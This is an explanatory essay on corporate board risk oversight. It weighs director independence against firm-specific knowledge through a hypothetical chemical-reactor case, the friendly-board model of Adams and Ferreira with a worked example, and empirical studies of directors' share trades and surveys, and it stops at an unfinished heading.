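# Director Independence versus Firm-Specific Knowledge in Board Risk Oversight

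## What are independence and firm-specific knowledge, and why do they pull apart?

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee a company, approve its largest decisions and, when necessary, replace its chief executive. Most directors of large American companies work elsewhere or have retired. Stock exchanges and lawmakers favour such outsiders because they can oppose a chief executive without risking their own jobs. But because they are outsiders, they usually know less about the company than its executives do, and they get much of their information from those executives.

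Suppose a chemical company's executives want to build a reactor that will run at a higher pressure than any the company has operated. The plan goes to the board's risk committee, which consists of a retired banker, a former regulator, a law professor and the finance chief of a supermarket chain. They receive a sixty-page paper in which engineers who report to the head of operations describe two "interruptions" at the pilot plant. The head of operations knows that both were emergency shutdowns and that his staff still disagree about the cause. No committee member depends on the company for a living, so any of them could vote against the reactor, but none knows to ask what the "interruptions" were.

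Nobody, including the head of operations, knows whether the full-size reactor will be safe. This is uncertainty, and insiders and outsiders share it. Insiders know the history of the pilot plant and outsiders do not, which is information asymmetry. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) make the same distinction in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* The committee could narrow the gap by visiting the site, hiring its own engineer or talking to staff in private. The time, effort and access this would take are the committee's information cost.

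### Who sits on a board, and what they know

An inside director is an executive or other employee who also sits on the board. An outside director is any member who is not an employee. This can include the company's banker, its lawyer or a large supplier, whom researchers often call "affiliated" or "grey" directors. An independent director is an outside director with no material tie to the firm, as listing rules or governance codes define it. The gap between "outside" and "independent" can be large. *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon, 2007) reports that a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) survey of the 1978–79 season classed nearly 30% of outside directors as affiliated.

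Formal independence means meeting written criteria, such as having no recent employment or business ties with the company. Independence of mind is the willingness and ability to disagree with management, whatever a director's formal status. A law professor on the risk committee may have no tie to the company and still defer to the chief executive who suggested her for the seat, while a head of research on the board may tell the same chief executive that he is wrong. Gordon cites a 1971 book in which Myles Mace described nominally independent directors as passive, and a 1989 book in which Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver still thought such a director more likely a "pawn" than a "potentate".

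American courts have mostly required only formal independence. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that personal friendship alone does not create reasonable doubt about a director's independence. A year earlier, in a case about the software company Oracle, Delaware's lower court had looked more closely and refused to accept a special committee of professors as independent.

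Directors both monitor and advise management. Monitoring means checking management's work, approving or blocking its decisions, or replacing it, as when a committee votes on the reactor. Advising means offering management counsel but leaving the decision to it, as when a director suggests a better contractor.

Both sorts of work require knowledge, and the kind of knowledge matters. A chemistry professor may know the technology, such as how reactions behave at high pressure. A retired executive of a rival company knows the industry, including what chemical plants cost, how they tend to fail and what inspectors look for. Firm-specific knowledge covers this company's own projects, people, systems and exposures, such as which plant manager postpones maintenance or which engineer doubted the pilot results. A company can recruit a professor or a rival's former executive who has no prior tie to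 it, but firm-specific knowledge comes only from the firm.

### What risk oversight asks of a director

Part of the committee's job is to set the company's risk appetite, meaning how much loss, and what kind, it will accept in pursuit of its aims. The committee might tolerate a year's delay on the reactor but refuse any process with more than a remote chance of killing someone. Executives whose bonuses rise with output have a reason to want a looser limit, which is an argument for letting people without that interest set it. But directors who don't know the plants may write a limit so vague that every project meets it.

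Directors must also test what management reports to them, which takes some suspicion and enough knowledge of the firm to notice what the engineers left out. The committee in the example has the standing to ask anything it likes, but it cannot tell from sixty competent-looking pages what to question.

Directors must sometimes stop a project, and a lack of independence can lead to different mistakes than a lack of knowledge. If their income depends on the chief executive, directors may approve a reactor they believe is dangerous. Independent directors who lack the knowledge to judge the reactor may approve it because they cannot see the danger, or may block a sound one because it frightens them. Duchin and colleagues warn more generally that poorly informed directors may push a firm down unprofitable paths.

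### Why knowledge and ties arrive together

People learn how a company works by working in it, or by dealing with it for years as its lawyer, banker or supplier. Over those years they also make friends there, perhaps acquire shares and a pension, and gain a stake in past decisions they helped make. For example, the head of operations knows the pilot plant as well as anyone, but also proposed the reactor and has a reputation that now depends on it.

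An outsider can learn about the firm after joining the board, but mostly from management. Executives write the board papers, choose which staff will present and arrange the site visits. They can shape what the board sees without lying; in the example, a choice of words was enough. Long service helps directors learn, but it also makes them more familiar with the executives, and the UK's governance code counts more than nine years on a board against a director's independence.

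Scholars have long recognised that outside directors know less about the firm than insiders do. Duchin and colleagues trace this idea to Berle and Means, whose 1932 book on the modern corporation described managers who were no longer controlled by shareholders. The economic models that Duchin and colleagues review assume that outsiders' interests are closer to those of shareholders, but that their information is worse or harder to get. Insiders know more but gain privately from some actions that reduce the firm's value. In these models, the best board includes both, with more outsiders where they can easily inform themselves.

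Firm-specific knowledge conflicts most clearly with formal independence, because the criteria for formal independence exclude the relationships that produce such knowledge. Loyalty and habit can weaken independence of mind, but so can ignorance, because a director who suspects that her objection is foolish will often keep it to herself. A well-informed director may find it easier to disagree. If so, adding formally independent directors without improving their information may produce less real challenge than one would expect from their number.

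### How American boards became independent

According to Gordon, the board of a large public company in the 1950s consisted of its senior officers, some outsiders with deep connections to the firm, and a few nominally independent members whom the chief executive had picked. Its main role was to advise. The term "independent director" came into use in corporate governance only in the 1970s, after several business failures and revelations of corporate bribery had persuaded reformers that boards should monitor management. Until then, people distinguished only between inside and outside directors, and in 1962 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) counted anyone who was not in management as an outside director.

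The strictest rules followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires every member of a listed company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts and auditors, to be independent. The federal regulation that implements it (eCFR) forbids members to accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company beyond their pay as directors. On 4 November 2003 the SEC (2003) approved new rules from the NYSE and Nasdaq, the two main American exchanges, that require a majority of the whole board to be independent. Companies in which one holder or group has more than half the votes may opt out of this requirement.

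Under the NYSE's general test, the board must itself determine that a director has no material relationship with the company. Both exchanges added fixed disqualifications, which the SEC's order in the Federal Register (2003) sets out:

| Tie | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Employee of the company, or close relative of an executive officer, within three years | Same period |
| Direct pay, other than directors' fees | Over $100,000 a year, within three years | Over $60,000 in the current or any of the past three years |
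| Business dealings | Employee or executive of a firm whose dealings with the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenues, whichever is greater, within three years | Partner, controlling shareholder or executive of an organisation whose dealings with the company exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenues, whichever is greater, in the current or any of the past three years |
| Audit | Work for the company's present or former auditor, within three years | Current partner of the outside auditor, or work on the company's audit within three years |

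The exchanges have since adjusted the figures; Mondaq (2008), a site for legal commentary, reported a rise in the direct-pay limit to $120,000.

At the chemical company, these tests exclude many of the people who could have questioned the word "interruptions". The engineer who ran the pilot plant must wait three years after leaving to count as independent, and by then some of what she knows is out of date. A manager at the firm that supplied the reactor vessel may fail because of that firm's business dealings with the company, while the supermarket executive passes easily.

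The rules do require some knowledge. Audit committee members at NYSE companies must be financially literate, or become so within a reasonable time, and one must have accounting or related financial expertise. This is knowledge of a discipline, which would transfer to any company. Companies must also adopt guidelines on directors' training and on their access to management and outside advisers. Under the U.S. Code, the audit committee may hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and employees may send it anonymous concerns about accounting or auditing. Both channels bypass management, though the second might not cover an engineer's concern about pressure valves. An NYSE audit committee must also "discuss policies with respect to risk assessment and risk management", which is a much weaker duty than having to approve or stop anything.

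Gordon estimates that independent directors held about 20% of seats at large public companies in 1950 and about 75% in 2005. In a sample of 81 mostly large firms that survived from 1935, the average share of insiders fell from 49% in 1950 to 41% in 1970, 26% in 1990 and 16% in 2000. Gordon built the long series for independents from studies with different samples and definitions, and for the years before 1970 he had to assume that the split between affiliated and independent outsiders was the same as in 1970. He thinks this overstates the early number of independents, so the true rise was probably steeper.

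Duchin and colleagues give firmer figures for the years around the new rules. The share of firms with an independent majority rose from about 76% in 2000 to 94% in 2005, and the average share of independent directors rose from about 60% to 71%. Most large companies therefore had independent majorities before the rule required them. The rule forced only a minority to change, and researchers later used this difference as a natural experiment.

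Gordon attributes the trend to two changes rather than to better company results, since studies had not found an economically significant effect on overall performance. First, companies came to treat shareholder value as their main purpose, which made directors with ties to management look conflicted. Second, share prices became more informative as regulators demanded fuller disclosure, so directors could judge a chief executive by the share price and had less need of private knowledge. As this happened, he writes, concern about the independents' "lack of a well-informed view about the firm" subsided. He also counts distance as an advantage, because insiders tend to overrate their own firm's plans.

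That reasoning works better for performance than for risk. Directors can learn from the share price that investors have lost faith in a strategy, but not that a plant has had two emergency shutdowns nobody outside it has heard of. A board that waits for the market to find out has already failed at risk oversight.

### Tobin's Q and endogeneity

Most research on whether independent directors do any good measures firm value, and much of it uses Tobin's Q, the firm's market value divided by the book or replacement value of its assets. Duchin and colleagues calculate Q as total assets plus the market value of equity, minus the book value of equity and deferred taxes, all divided by total assets. A Q of 2 means that investors value the firm at about twice the book value of its assets. Because Q reflects investors' opinion of a company's prospects, a firm with a concealed hazard can have a high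 Q until an accident happens.

Endogeneity is the problem that the board affects performance, but performance and other factors also affect the board. A company that has just lost a lot of money may appoint outsiders to reassure investors, and an industry slump may change both a company's profits and its board. In either case, outsiders will be correlated with poor results they did not cause.

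## Why might a chief executive tell an independent board less?

Directors who rely on a chief executive for information may get less of it if he expects them to use it to overrule him. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) models this problem and concludes that shareholders sometimes do better with a friendly board, one that finds it hard to oppose the chief executive and so monitors him less. He will tell such a board things he would keep from a more independent one.

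The model makes four assumptions. The chief executive dislikes monitoring because he values control. He likes advice because it makes the firm more valuable and leaves the choice to him. Directors advise and monitor better when they know more. They depend on him for the firm-specific knowledge they need to do both.

If the head of the chemical company tells his directors that the "interruptions" at the pilot plant were emergency shutdowns, they may suggest a safer design, which he would welcome, or they may use the information to force one on him. He cannot get their advice without giving them facts they could use to overrule him.

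### How the model works

Adams and Ferreira represent the board's independence by a number, I, between 0 and 1, which measures how easily directors can oppose the chief executive. It is therefore closer to independence of mind than to formal independence. A board of his old friends would score low even if they all met the stock exchange's criteria. Inside directors also lower the score, because their careers depend on him. Adams and Ferreira recognise that insiders might monitor better because they know more, but they leave this out of the model because the best board would then consist entirely of insiders. In this model, therefore, an inside director brings no extra knowledge, and a friendly board is better informed only because the chief executive chooses to inform it.

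Events unfold over four periods:

- **Period 0.** Shareholders hire the chief executive and elect a board with independence I. Boards change slowly, so he can rely on that level of independence when he later decides what to say.
- **Period 1.** The firm faces an unusual decision, and the chief executive learns which set of possible projects is worth examining. With probability c he alone learns this. Otherwise the board learns it too. If he alone knows, he decides whether to tell the board.
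- **Period 2.** The directors have time to examine one set of projects. If they know the right set, they discover which project in it is best for shareholders. If they don't, they discover nothing useful. They also decide how hard to monitor, which means choosing the probability, π, that they will be able to impose their own choice.
- **Period 3.** With probability π the board chooses the project. Otherwise the chief executive chooses it, after hearing the board's advice.

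To make this concrete, let the "project" be the reactor's safety margin, on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin that is best for shareholders is ε, and before anyone investigates, every value on the scale is equally likely. The margin that the firm adopts is y. The payoffs are:

- Shareholders: −(y − ε)²
- Chief executive: −(y − ε + g)², plus b if he keeps control of the decision
- Board: −(y − ε)² − π²/(2I)

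Shareholders lose the square of the difference between the actual margin and the one that is best for them. The chief executive prefers a margin thinner than that by g, his bias. Keeping control is worth b to him whatever he decides, because a chief executive whom the board has overruled may lose his subordinates' respect and some of his value to other employers. Directors want what shareholders want, except that they lose π²/(2I) by opposing him, where π is how intensely they monitor him and I is the board's independence. Halving I doubles this loss, so friendlier boards monitor less.

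### Why the board's advice is vague

Suppose the directors find that the best margin is 0.60 but fail to take control of the decision. If the chief executive's bias is 0.05, he will set the margin 0.05 below whatever he believes is best. If he believed any figure the directors gave him, they would tell him 0.65 so that he would choose 0.60. He can foresee this, so he would not believe an exact figure.

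Adams and Ferreira borrow the solution from Crawford and Sobel's 1982 analysis of "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send. The directors can credibly tell him only that the best margin lies within a certain range. He takes the middle of the range and subtracts his bias. The number of ranges, N, is the smallest whole number that is at least

−½ + ½√(1 + 2/g).

Even after hearing this advice he remains partly uncertain about ε. The variance that remains, V, is

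V = 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3.

Without any advice, the variance is V₀ = 1/12, or about 0.083. A smaller bias allows more ranges and so more precise advice. Cheap-talk models usually have several equilibria, and Adams and Ferreira follow the usual practice of picking the most informative one. In a less informative equilibrium, the chief executive would have less to gain from talking to the board. They also say that most of their results would hold if directors always told the truth, so the vagueness of the advice matters less than the chief executive's earlier decision whether to inform the board.

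### When he tells the board what he knows

A board that knows which projects to examine chooses a monitoring intensity of I(V + g²), and a board that does not know chooses Ig². The uninformed board still has some reason to take control, since it can at least remove his bias, but it has less to gain. By informing the directors, the chief executive therefore raises the chance that they will overrule him by IV. He does so only if

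V₀ − V + IV(V − b) ≥ 0.

The term V₀ − V is his gain from better advice. With the extra probability IV he loses control, which costs him b, though he recovers V because an informed board makes no error about ε. When b is larger than V, the condition gives a threshold:

I′ = (V₀ − V) / [V(b − V)].

If the board's independence is at or below I′, he tells it everything he knows. If it is above I′, he tells it nothing.

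The model treats the board as a single person with a single level of independence, so the chief executive makes one decision about what to tell the whole board, rather than confiding in a few friendly directors and avoiding the others. The abstract of the published *A Theory of Friendly Boards* likewise refers only to sharing information with "the board". Adding one friendly adviser to a hostile board would change what he says only if it made the whole board less likely to oppose him. Separate research covers individual advisers. For example, *Advisory Directors* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) studies directors dedicated to giving the chief executive strategic counsel.

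### Which board shareholders choose

Shareholders know how the chief executive will behave and choose I accordingly. The model has three possible outcomes:

- If he does not value control much, I′ reaches 1. Shareholders elect a fully independent board, and he informs it.
- If he values control more, shareholders may lower the board's independence to exactly I′, the highest level at which he will still talk.
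- If he values control so much that keeping him talking would require a very friendly board, shareholders may give up on disclosure. They elect a fully independent board and accept that he will tell it nothing.

The best level of independence therefore starts at 1, falls as b rises, and may then jump back to 1. A fully independent board may mean either that the chief executive shares information freely or that shareholders no longer expect him to.

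Lemma 1 of the paper shows that there is always a threshold c₀, below 1, such that if the probability c exceeds it, shareholders never choose a board that the chief executive will not talk to. When c is high, directors can rarely learn the facts by themselves. An independent board that he does not inform is then a poor adviser and a poor monitor, because it can take control of the decision without knowing what to decide.

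### A worked example

This example uses a bias g of 0.05, a control benefit b of 10 and a probability c of 0.5. These values are illustrative and are not estimated from real firms.

The formula for N gives 2.70, so there are three ranges. The directors can tell the chief executive that the best safety margin lies between 0 and 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or between 0.47 and 1. If they tell him it is in the highest range, he chooses about 0.68. This advice reduces the variance from 0.083 to about 0.016, and the threshold I′ is 0.0674 / (0.0159 × 9.98), or about 0.42.

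| Control benefit b | Independence I | Does he inform the board? | Chance that the board imposes its choice | Shareholders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | No | 1.8% if it learns the facts itself, 0.25% if not | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.42 | Yes | 0.8% | 0.018 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1.8% | 0.018 |

With b at 10, the chief executive would gain about 0.067 from a fully independent board's advice but lose about 0.159 from the extra risk of losing control, so he doesn't inform it. Shareholders cut their expected loss by almost two-thirds if they elect the friendlier board. With b at 1, he loses only about 0.016 from the risk and informs even a fully independent board. He stops informing it when b rises above about 4.25.

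The board in this example hardly ever overrules the chief executive. Even when it is fully independent and fully informed, its monitoring succeeds less than 2% of the time, and in the model that figure stays below 15% for any bias small enough to allow informative advice. Shareholders would lose 0.0184 with an informed board that never overruled him, against 0.0181 with an informed and fully independent one. Nearly all the benefit of disclosure therefore comes from advice, and shareholders give up almost nothing by electing a friendlier board. This is also why c₀ is only about 0.005 here, meaning that shareholders would accept silence only if directors could almost always learn the facts unaided.

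The example therefore shows how the mechanism works but not how large its effect is in practice. Risk committee members must sometimes stop a project, so if they are less willing to oppose management, the harm could be much greater than in the example.

### Could the board simply demand the information?

In the model the chief executive always has the information, so the board could in principle punish him whenever he failed to share it. Adams and Ferreira rule out such punishment because directors who spend little time in the firm may not know what to ask for. If there is a good chance that he has nothing to report, the board cannot sensibly punish him for saying nothing.

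Shareholders might also pay the chief executive to disclose what he knows. Adams and Ferreira (2003), in an earlier version of the paper, find that he will do so if he owns enough shares, since better advice makes them more valuable. But paying him enough to disclose may cost too much, for instance if an unexpected project comes up after the board has settled his pay. In the worked example, informing a fully independent board would leave him worse off by about 0.092, while shareholders would gain about 0.068. If a unit is worth the same to both sides, compensating him would cost shareholders more than they would gain.

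In the 2003 version, the chief executive worries about losing his job rather than his control over projects. The directors think well enough of him to keep him, so anything that helps them judge his ability more accurately can only hurt him. Friendly boards can still be best in this version.

I think the argument against compulsory disclosure is strongest for unusual strategic decisions and weaker for hazards that directors can define in advance.

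A board can require a report of every emergency shutdown without knowing what caused the last one. The model also makes disclosure all or nothing, so the chief executive cannot report an event and choose a mild word for it, as the chemical company's engineers did.

### Could the board find out for itself?

In the model, directors have a fixed chance of learning the facts without the chief executive, whereas a real board could improve its chances by working harder. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), a guide to the panels that advise AI developers on ethics, warns that information from the company may be biased or buried in long documents. It suggests that members build relationships with a few trusted employees, though this takes more time. In Gregor and Michaeli (2021), *How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?*, a board receives a report from an empire-building chief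 executive, then chooses whether to collect more information before it votes.

Even if better sources cut c from 0.5 to 0.1 in the worked example, shareholders would still lose about 0.025 with a fully independent board from which the chief executive withheld information, compared with 0.018 with the friendly board. But this result again reflects how rarely monitoring succeeds in the example.

Outside information may also change what insiders are willing to say. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) models a headquarters that commissions a public study while a local manager has private knowledge about something else. The study's result can widen or narrow the disagreement between them. For example, after an optimistic demand forecast, the manager wants to expand by more than headquarters does. The most valuable result in this model is one that removes the disagreement,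 because the manager then shares everything she knows.

Adams and Ferreira also assume that the chief executive already has his information, and Gregor and Michaeli (2024) point out that the earlier work on friendly boards does the same. In Gregor and Michaeli (2022), *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency*, he must first collect it, and a board whose preferences differ from his can then have an advantage.

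### Choosing projects that the board cannot follow

If directors can investigate, a chief executive may respond by choosing projects that are harder to understand. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) models this with a board of fixed size, made up of monitors, who try to uncover what the chief executive knows, and advisers, who look for useful information that he lacks. More monitors therefore mean fewer advisers. The chief executive wants to invest more than is good for shareholders, and either he or the board has the right to decide how much.

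Some information is lost whether the board or the chief executive decides. If the board decides and its monitors have not learned what he knows, it must rely on his vague account. If he decides, he uses everything he knows, but he invests too much and hears only a vague account of what the advisers found. Shareholders therefore do best to let him decide unless his bias toward investing is large.

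Now suppose that he can choose how complex the project is, meaning how much private information he has about it. Directors can see the complexity but cannot forbid it by contract. The more complex the project is, the more the board loses by relying on his vague account, and beyond a certain level it prefers to let him decide. So he chooses just enough complexity to reach that level. At the chemical company, he might prefer a novel process to one that directors could compare with other firms' plants, because they would then have to leave the decision to him.

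Making the firm more complex helps the chief executive only when his bias is neither small nor very large. If it is small, the board will let him decide anyway. If it is very large, no feasible amount of complexity will persuade the board to do so. In Baldenius and colleagues' numerical illustration, where he can raise the range of his private information from 2 to 3.5, he does so when his bias is between about 0.17 and 0.97. The models that Duchin and colleagues reviewed treat some firms as harder for outsiders to understand than others, and in Baldenius and colleagues' model the chief executive helps to make them so.

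Shareholders can sometimes prevent a chief executive from gaining control of a decision by making the project complex. To do this, they elect a board with many advisers before he chooses the project. Such a board is likely to find useful information of its own, which it can use best by making the decision itself, so it will keep the decision even when the project is complex. Shareholders give up nothing by doing this when he has little room to add complexity. In other cases they must accept more advisers than they would otherwise want, and when they only slightly prefer the board to decide, they do better to let him decide.

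The advisers here are very different from Adams and Ferreira's friendly directors. A chief executive who can influence nominations may want *more* monitors than shareholders do, because a board full of monitors is more likely to leave decisions to him. Baldenius and colleagues infer that rules that push boards towards monitoring, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, may hurt shareholders in firms with the most biased chief executives. The published version, *Board composition and CEO power* (2014), keeps this conclusion.

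The argument made by Baldenius and colleagues depends on directors being either monitors or advisers, though they admit that many could be both. They also assume that complexity does not make monitoring harder, which seems doubtful for a reactor. They warn against equating monitors with outsiders. Former regulators and bankers may be natural monitors, but a former entrepreneur, who is also an outsider, may be more useful as an adviser.

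### Directors with aims of their own

Both models assume that directors want what is best for shareholders, apart from any reluctance to oppose the chief executive. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2019) drops this assumption. It finds that friendly boards have less incentive to gather information but communicate better with management, and that the best kind of bias depends on how much more the chief executive knows at the start. In an earlier draft, if the board cannot commit itself in advance, a somewhat friendly board is best when the chief executive's information advantage is large, and a somewhat antagonistic one when it is small. A 2024 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Biased Boards*, suggests that creditors, former regulators and academics may make aggressive directors because they care mostly about their reputations, and cites the brief removal of OpenAI's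 chief executive as an extreme case of antagonism.

An independent director may therefore have a bias too. The former regulator on the chemical company's committee might block a sound reactor because an accident would damage her reputation, while nobody would blame her for rejecting a profitable one. Stricter legal duties may not fix this. Qiu, in *Board fiduciary duty, communication, and compensation*, finds that they can weaken directors' incentive to work when the conflict with the chief executive is severe.

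Independence does not always make communication worse. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models auditors and treats an auditor as more independent if she loses less by rejecting a manager's report. Greater independence usually leads her to communicate more precisely, though this pattern can reverse. Whether friendliness improves advice therefore depends on what the adviser can refuse and how much she loses by refusing.

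### Harm to people outside the firm

In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders care only about the value of the firm. If the reactor might poison a nearby town, its residents would want a larger safety margin than ε, but the shareholders' payoff doesn't reflect this. Adams and Ferreira also consider directors who weigh the interests of other groups, such as the workers' representatives on German supervisory boards. They find that advice is better when the board's preferences are closer to the manager's, so the chief executive would be less likely to believe advice from a director who represented the town.

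A friendly board that is best for shareholders may therefore be too friendly for the town, which would be harmed by an accident but doesn't share the profits. Some evidence suggests that friendly boards carry risks for investors too. *The Effect of Friendly Boards on Asset Prices* (2025) reports that firms with friendly boards have a higher risk of sudden share-price crashes, though this is a correlation, and a share-price crash is different from an industrial accident.

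A more independent board would not necessarily protect the town either. Its directors would be more willing to stop a dangerous reactor, but they would be less able to recognise one if the chief executive stopped telling them about the shutdowns.

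## How much less do independent directors know, and do managers hold back?

The friendly-board model assumes that directors know less than the chief executive and predicts that he will sometimes withhold information from them. The knowledge gap might be large even if every executive were candid, or it might be modest and mostly due to managers holding back information.

Nobody can set directors and executives an examination on their own firm, so researchers have looked for situations in which knowledge leaves a trace.

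### Share trades as a test of knowledge

Directors and executives of American listed companies must report to the SEC when they trade their own company's shares. Someone who knows good news before the market does can buy before the price rises. In *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010), Ravina and Sapienza used these reports to compare what independent directors and executives of the same firm earned. Their data cover about 528,000 trades between 1986 and 2003, by 94,054 people at 10,654 firms outside finance and utilities. For each purchase, they calculated how much someone who copied it would have earned above the market over periods of up to 180 trading days, or about eight and a half months.

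Executives beat the market by 12.10% over 180 trading days, and independent directors by about 10%. Over 30 trading days the two groups were only half a percentage point apart. If executives had all the inside information, as Ravina and Sapienza assume, then independent directors had most of it.

The average hides large differences between firms:

| Purchases held for 180 trading days | Executives' return above the market | Independent directors' shortfall |
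|---|---|---|
| All firms | 12.10% | 2.12 points |
| Firms in the third quarter by share-price volatility | 9.55% | 0.33 points (not statistically significant) |
| Most volatile quarter of firms | 31.78% | 4.91 points |
| Strongest shareholder rights | About 1% (not statistically significant) | None |
| Weakest shareholder rights | About 21% | 6.10 points |

"Independent" here covers nearly every director who is neither an employee nor the owner of more than 10% of the shares. Ravina and Sapienza also tried a stricter British definition, which excludes former employees and anyone with business or family ties to the firm. About three in ten of their observations on independent directors did not meet it. Directors who met it trailed executives by as much as 4.44 points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero difference.

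Directors seem to learn more when they have a reason to. Those with the smallest shareholdings, worth about $6,000 or less, trailed executives by 8.52 points. Those who attended fewer than 75% of meetings also did worse, though not at every horizon.

Another possible explanation for directors' profits is that executives pass them tips in return for lax oversight. Ravina and Sapienza reasoned that such tips would go mainly to the directors who set executives' pay or choose new board members. But strictly independent directors on compensation committees did 17.67 points worse than executives, while those on audit committees did 1.89 points better. Ravina and Sapienza take this as tentative evidence that directors learn from their committee work. The audit committee result has a standard error of 5.89, so it is weak evidence by itself.

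### Why trading profits are a poor guide to hazards

A gap of two points in trading returns may understate how much less independent directors know, because trading shares profitably takes only a narrow sort of knowledge. The supermarket finance chief on the chemical company's board sees the next quarter's results before the public does. If they are good, he can buy shares and do nearly as well as the head of operations without knowing anything about the pilot plant. Two people can also earn the same return by trading on different facts.

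Trades are especially unlikely to reveal knowledge of a hazard. A reactor might run for ten years before it fails, but the researchers track returns for only 180 trading days after a trade. A director who feared an accident would have to sell, but people also sell to diversify or to turn a share grant into cash. She might also hesitate to sell on undisclosed bad news because doing so could be illegal. Neither executives nor independent directors beat the market on ordinary sales.

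To get round this, Ravina and Sapienza looked at sales in the 120 trading days before unusually steep falls in a firm's share price, and at sales around corrections to published accounts. In both cases independent directors beat the market, as executives did, so they do hear some bad news early. However, a price fall reflects only bad news that has reached investors, and checking the accounts is the audit committee's job, so neither test would detect a hazard that stayed secret.

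The measured gap may understate the true one. Only about half of the independent directors at an average firm trade in a given year, and directors who know little may prefer not to trade. Executives also cut back their trading around quarterly announcements more than directors do, perhaps because they fear breaking insider-trading rules. They may therefore give up some of their most profitable opportunities.

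### The same person in two roles

Cavaco, Crifo and colleagues (2014), in *Independent directors*, studied the gap through firms' operating performance. They followed 1,313 directors of 108 large French companies from 2006 to 2011. About a quarter sat on more than one of the boards, and a person could be independent at one company but affiliated at another, for example because she represented a large shareholder there. These cases helped them separate the effect of the role from the effect of the person holding it. They borrowed the method from labour economists, who use workers' moves between employers to judge how much of a wage reflects the worker and how much the firm.

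After controlling for differences between individual directors, Cavaco, Crifo and colleagues found that independence was associated with lower operating performance. But the people companies chose as independent directors tended to have more ability than affiliated directors. Ability here means the part of performance that follows a person from board to board. Because these two effects go in opposite directions, the researchers describe the overall effect of board independence as ambiguous in the version published in 2017.

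They explain the first result by saying that independent directors lack information, and that this hurts the firm more than closer monitoring helps it. They inferred this without measuring what any director knew. They also compared independent directors with affiliated ones rather than with executives, and affiliated directors may help a firm in other ways, such as by bringing in business. However, they found that experience in the firm's industry, or informal ties to other board members through elite institutions, seemed to make up some of the deficit, as one would expect if information were the problem.

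The French results suggest a larger handicap than the American trades do. I would trust the French results more as a guide to how well directors do their job, and the trades more as a guide to what they have heard. Neither measures how well directors understand the risks their firm is taking.

### Do managers widen the gap?

In the American trades, independent directors earned as much as executives at firms with the strongest shareholder rights, but about six points less at firms with the weakest. Ravina and Sapienza think that better-governed firms may have better ways of getting information to the board. If so, the gap depends partly on how a firm treats its directors. But executives at badly governed firms may feel freer to trade on what they know, which would widen the gap even if directors were told just as much. The pattern is also uneven, since firms one step from the bottom of the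 scale show no significant gap.

For *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (2009), Adams, who co-developed the friendly-board model, sent a questionnaire to all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of listed Swedish companies. Replies came from 502 directors and 126 chief executives or their deputies. Sweden's national statistics office collected the answers and removed the names, which should have made it easier to be candid. Under Swedish law or practice, no more than one senior manager may sit on a board.

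Adams asked directors to think of a recent strategic decision and rate statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), including whether management had given them sufficient information. To find out how they saw their role, she asked whether the chief executive often sought their advice and whether they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy.

Directors who leaned towards evaluation were less likely to say they had voiced their views. For each extra point on the evaluation question, the odds of a higher answer about speaking up were about 22% lower. They also felt that management valued their contributions less. Directors whom the chief executive often consulted spoke up more, felt more valued and thought themselves better informed.

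Part of the first result comes from the wording. A director who agrees that he spends more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy has already said that he contributes relatively little to strategy, so it is not very surprising that he spoke less in a strategic discussion. Causation could also run the other way, since a director whom the chief executive ignores may come to see himself as a monitor.

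The survey gives the model less support on information than one might expect. Monitors did not report receiving significantly less information. In one version of the analysis, monitors who worked in the firm's own industry felt less informed, but this result is only weakly significant. Directors overall were content with the information they received, rating it 4.8 out of 6 on average.

Their satisfaction is hard to interpret. The law professor on the chemical company's risk committee, who has not heard about the emergency shutdowns, would probably agree that she had received sufficient information. Only someone who already knew about the shutdowns could tell that she had not. Adams did not ask chief executives whether they had told their boards enough, because she doubted they would admit it if they had not.

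### Friends of the chief executive

Adams also asked directors whether they were friends with the chief executive. Those who agreed more strongly were more likely to say that he sought their advice, which fits the friendly-board model. But they were no less likely to describe themselves as monitors, although friendly boards monitor less in the model.

Breno Schmidt's study, first circulated in 2008 as *Costs and Benefits of "Friendly" Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions*, compares shareholders' returns on takeovers with and without social ties between directors and the chief executive, such as a shared university or membership of the same organisation. According to Adams's summary, returns were higher with ties when the firm had more need of advice, for example because it was buying a company in another industry. Ties were also less common at firms that needed more monitoring, as one would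 expect if shareholders choose friendly boards for the firms where these do least harm.

Shared schooling is a rough proxy for friendship. Among the 187 Swedish directors Adams could check, attending the same university as the chief executive correlated only about 0.15 with calling him a friend. Such a loose measure would usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one, so it doesn't count much against Schmidt's finding. A more serious doubt is that well-connected chief executives may be better at finding takeovers, regardless of what they tell their boards.

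Friendship between directors and the chief executive looks worse when the board has to act against him. Cavaco and colleagues cite a 2013 study of French companies by Kramarz and Thesmar, in which social networks made a board less likely to dismiss the chief executive of an underperforming firm and were associated with higher pay for him. At the chemical company, a friend on the risk committee may hear the chief executive's doubts about the reactor, but if he has made up his mind, the committee needs someone who will vote against him.

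These findings make the friendly-board mechanism plausible, but none of them shows a chief executive withholding information. A researcher who sees only what reached the board cannot tell whether the chief executive withheld something or had nothing to report. The survey and merger results would look much the same if chief executives told every board the same things but listened more to their friends.

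### Insiders who can afford to speak

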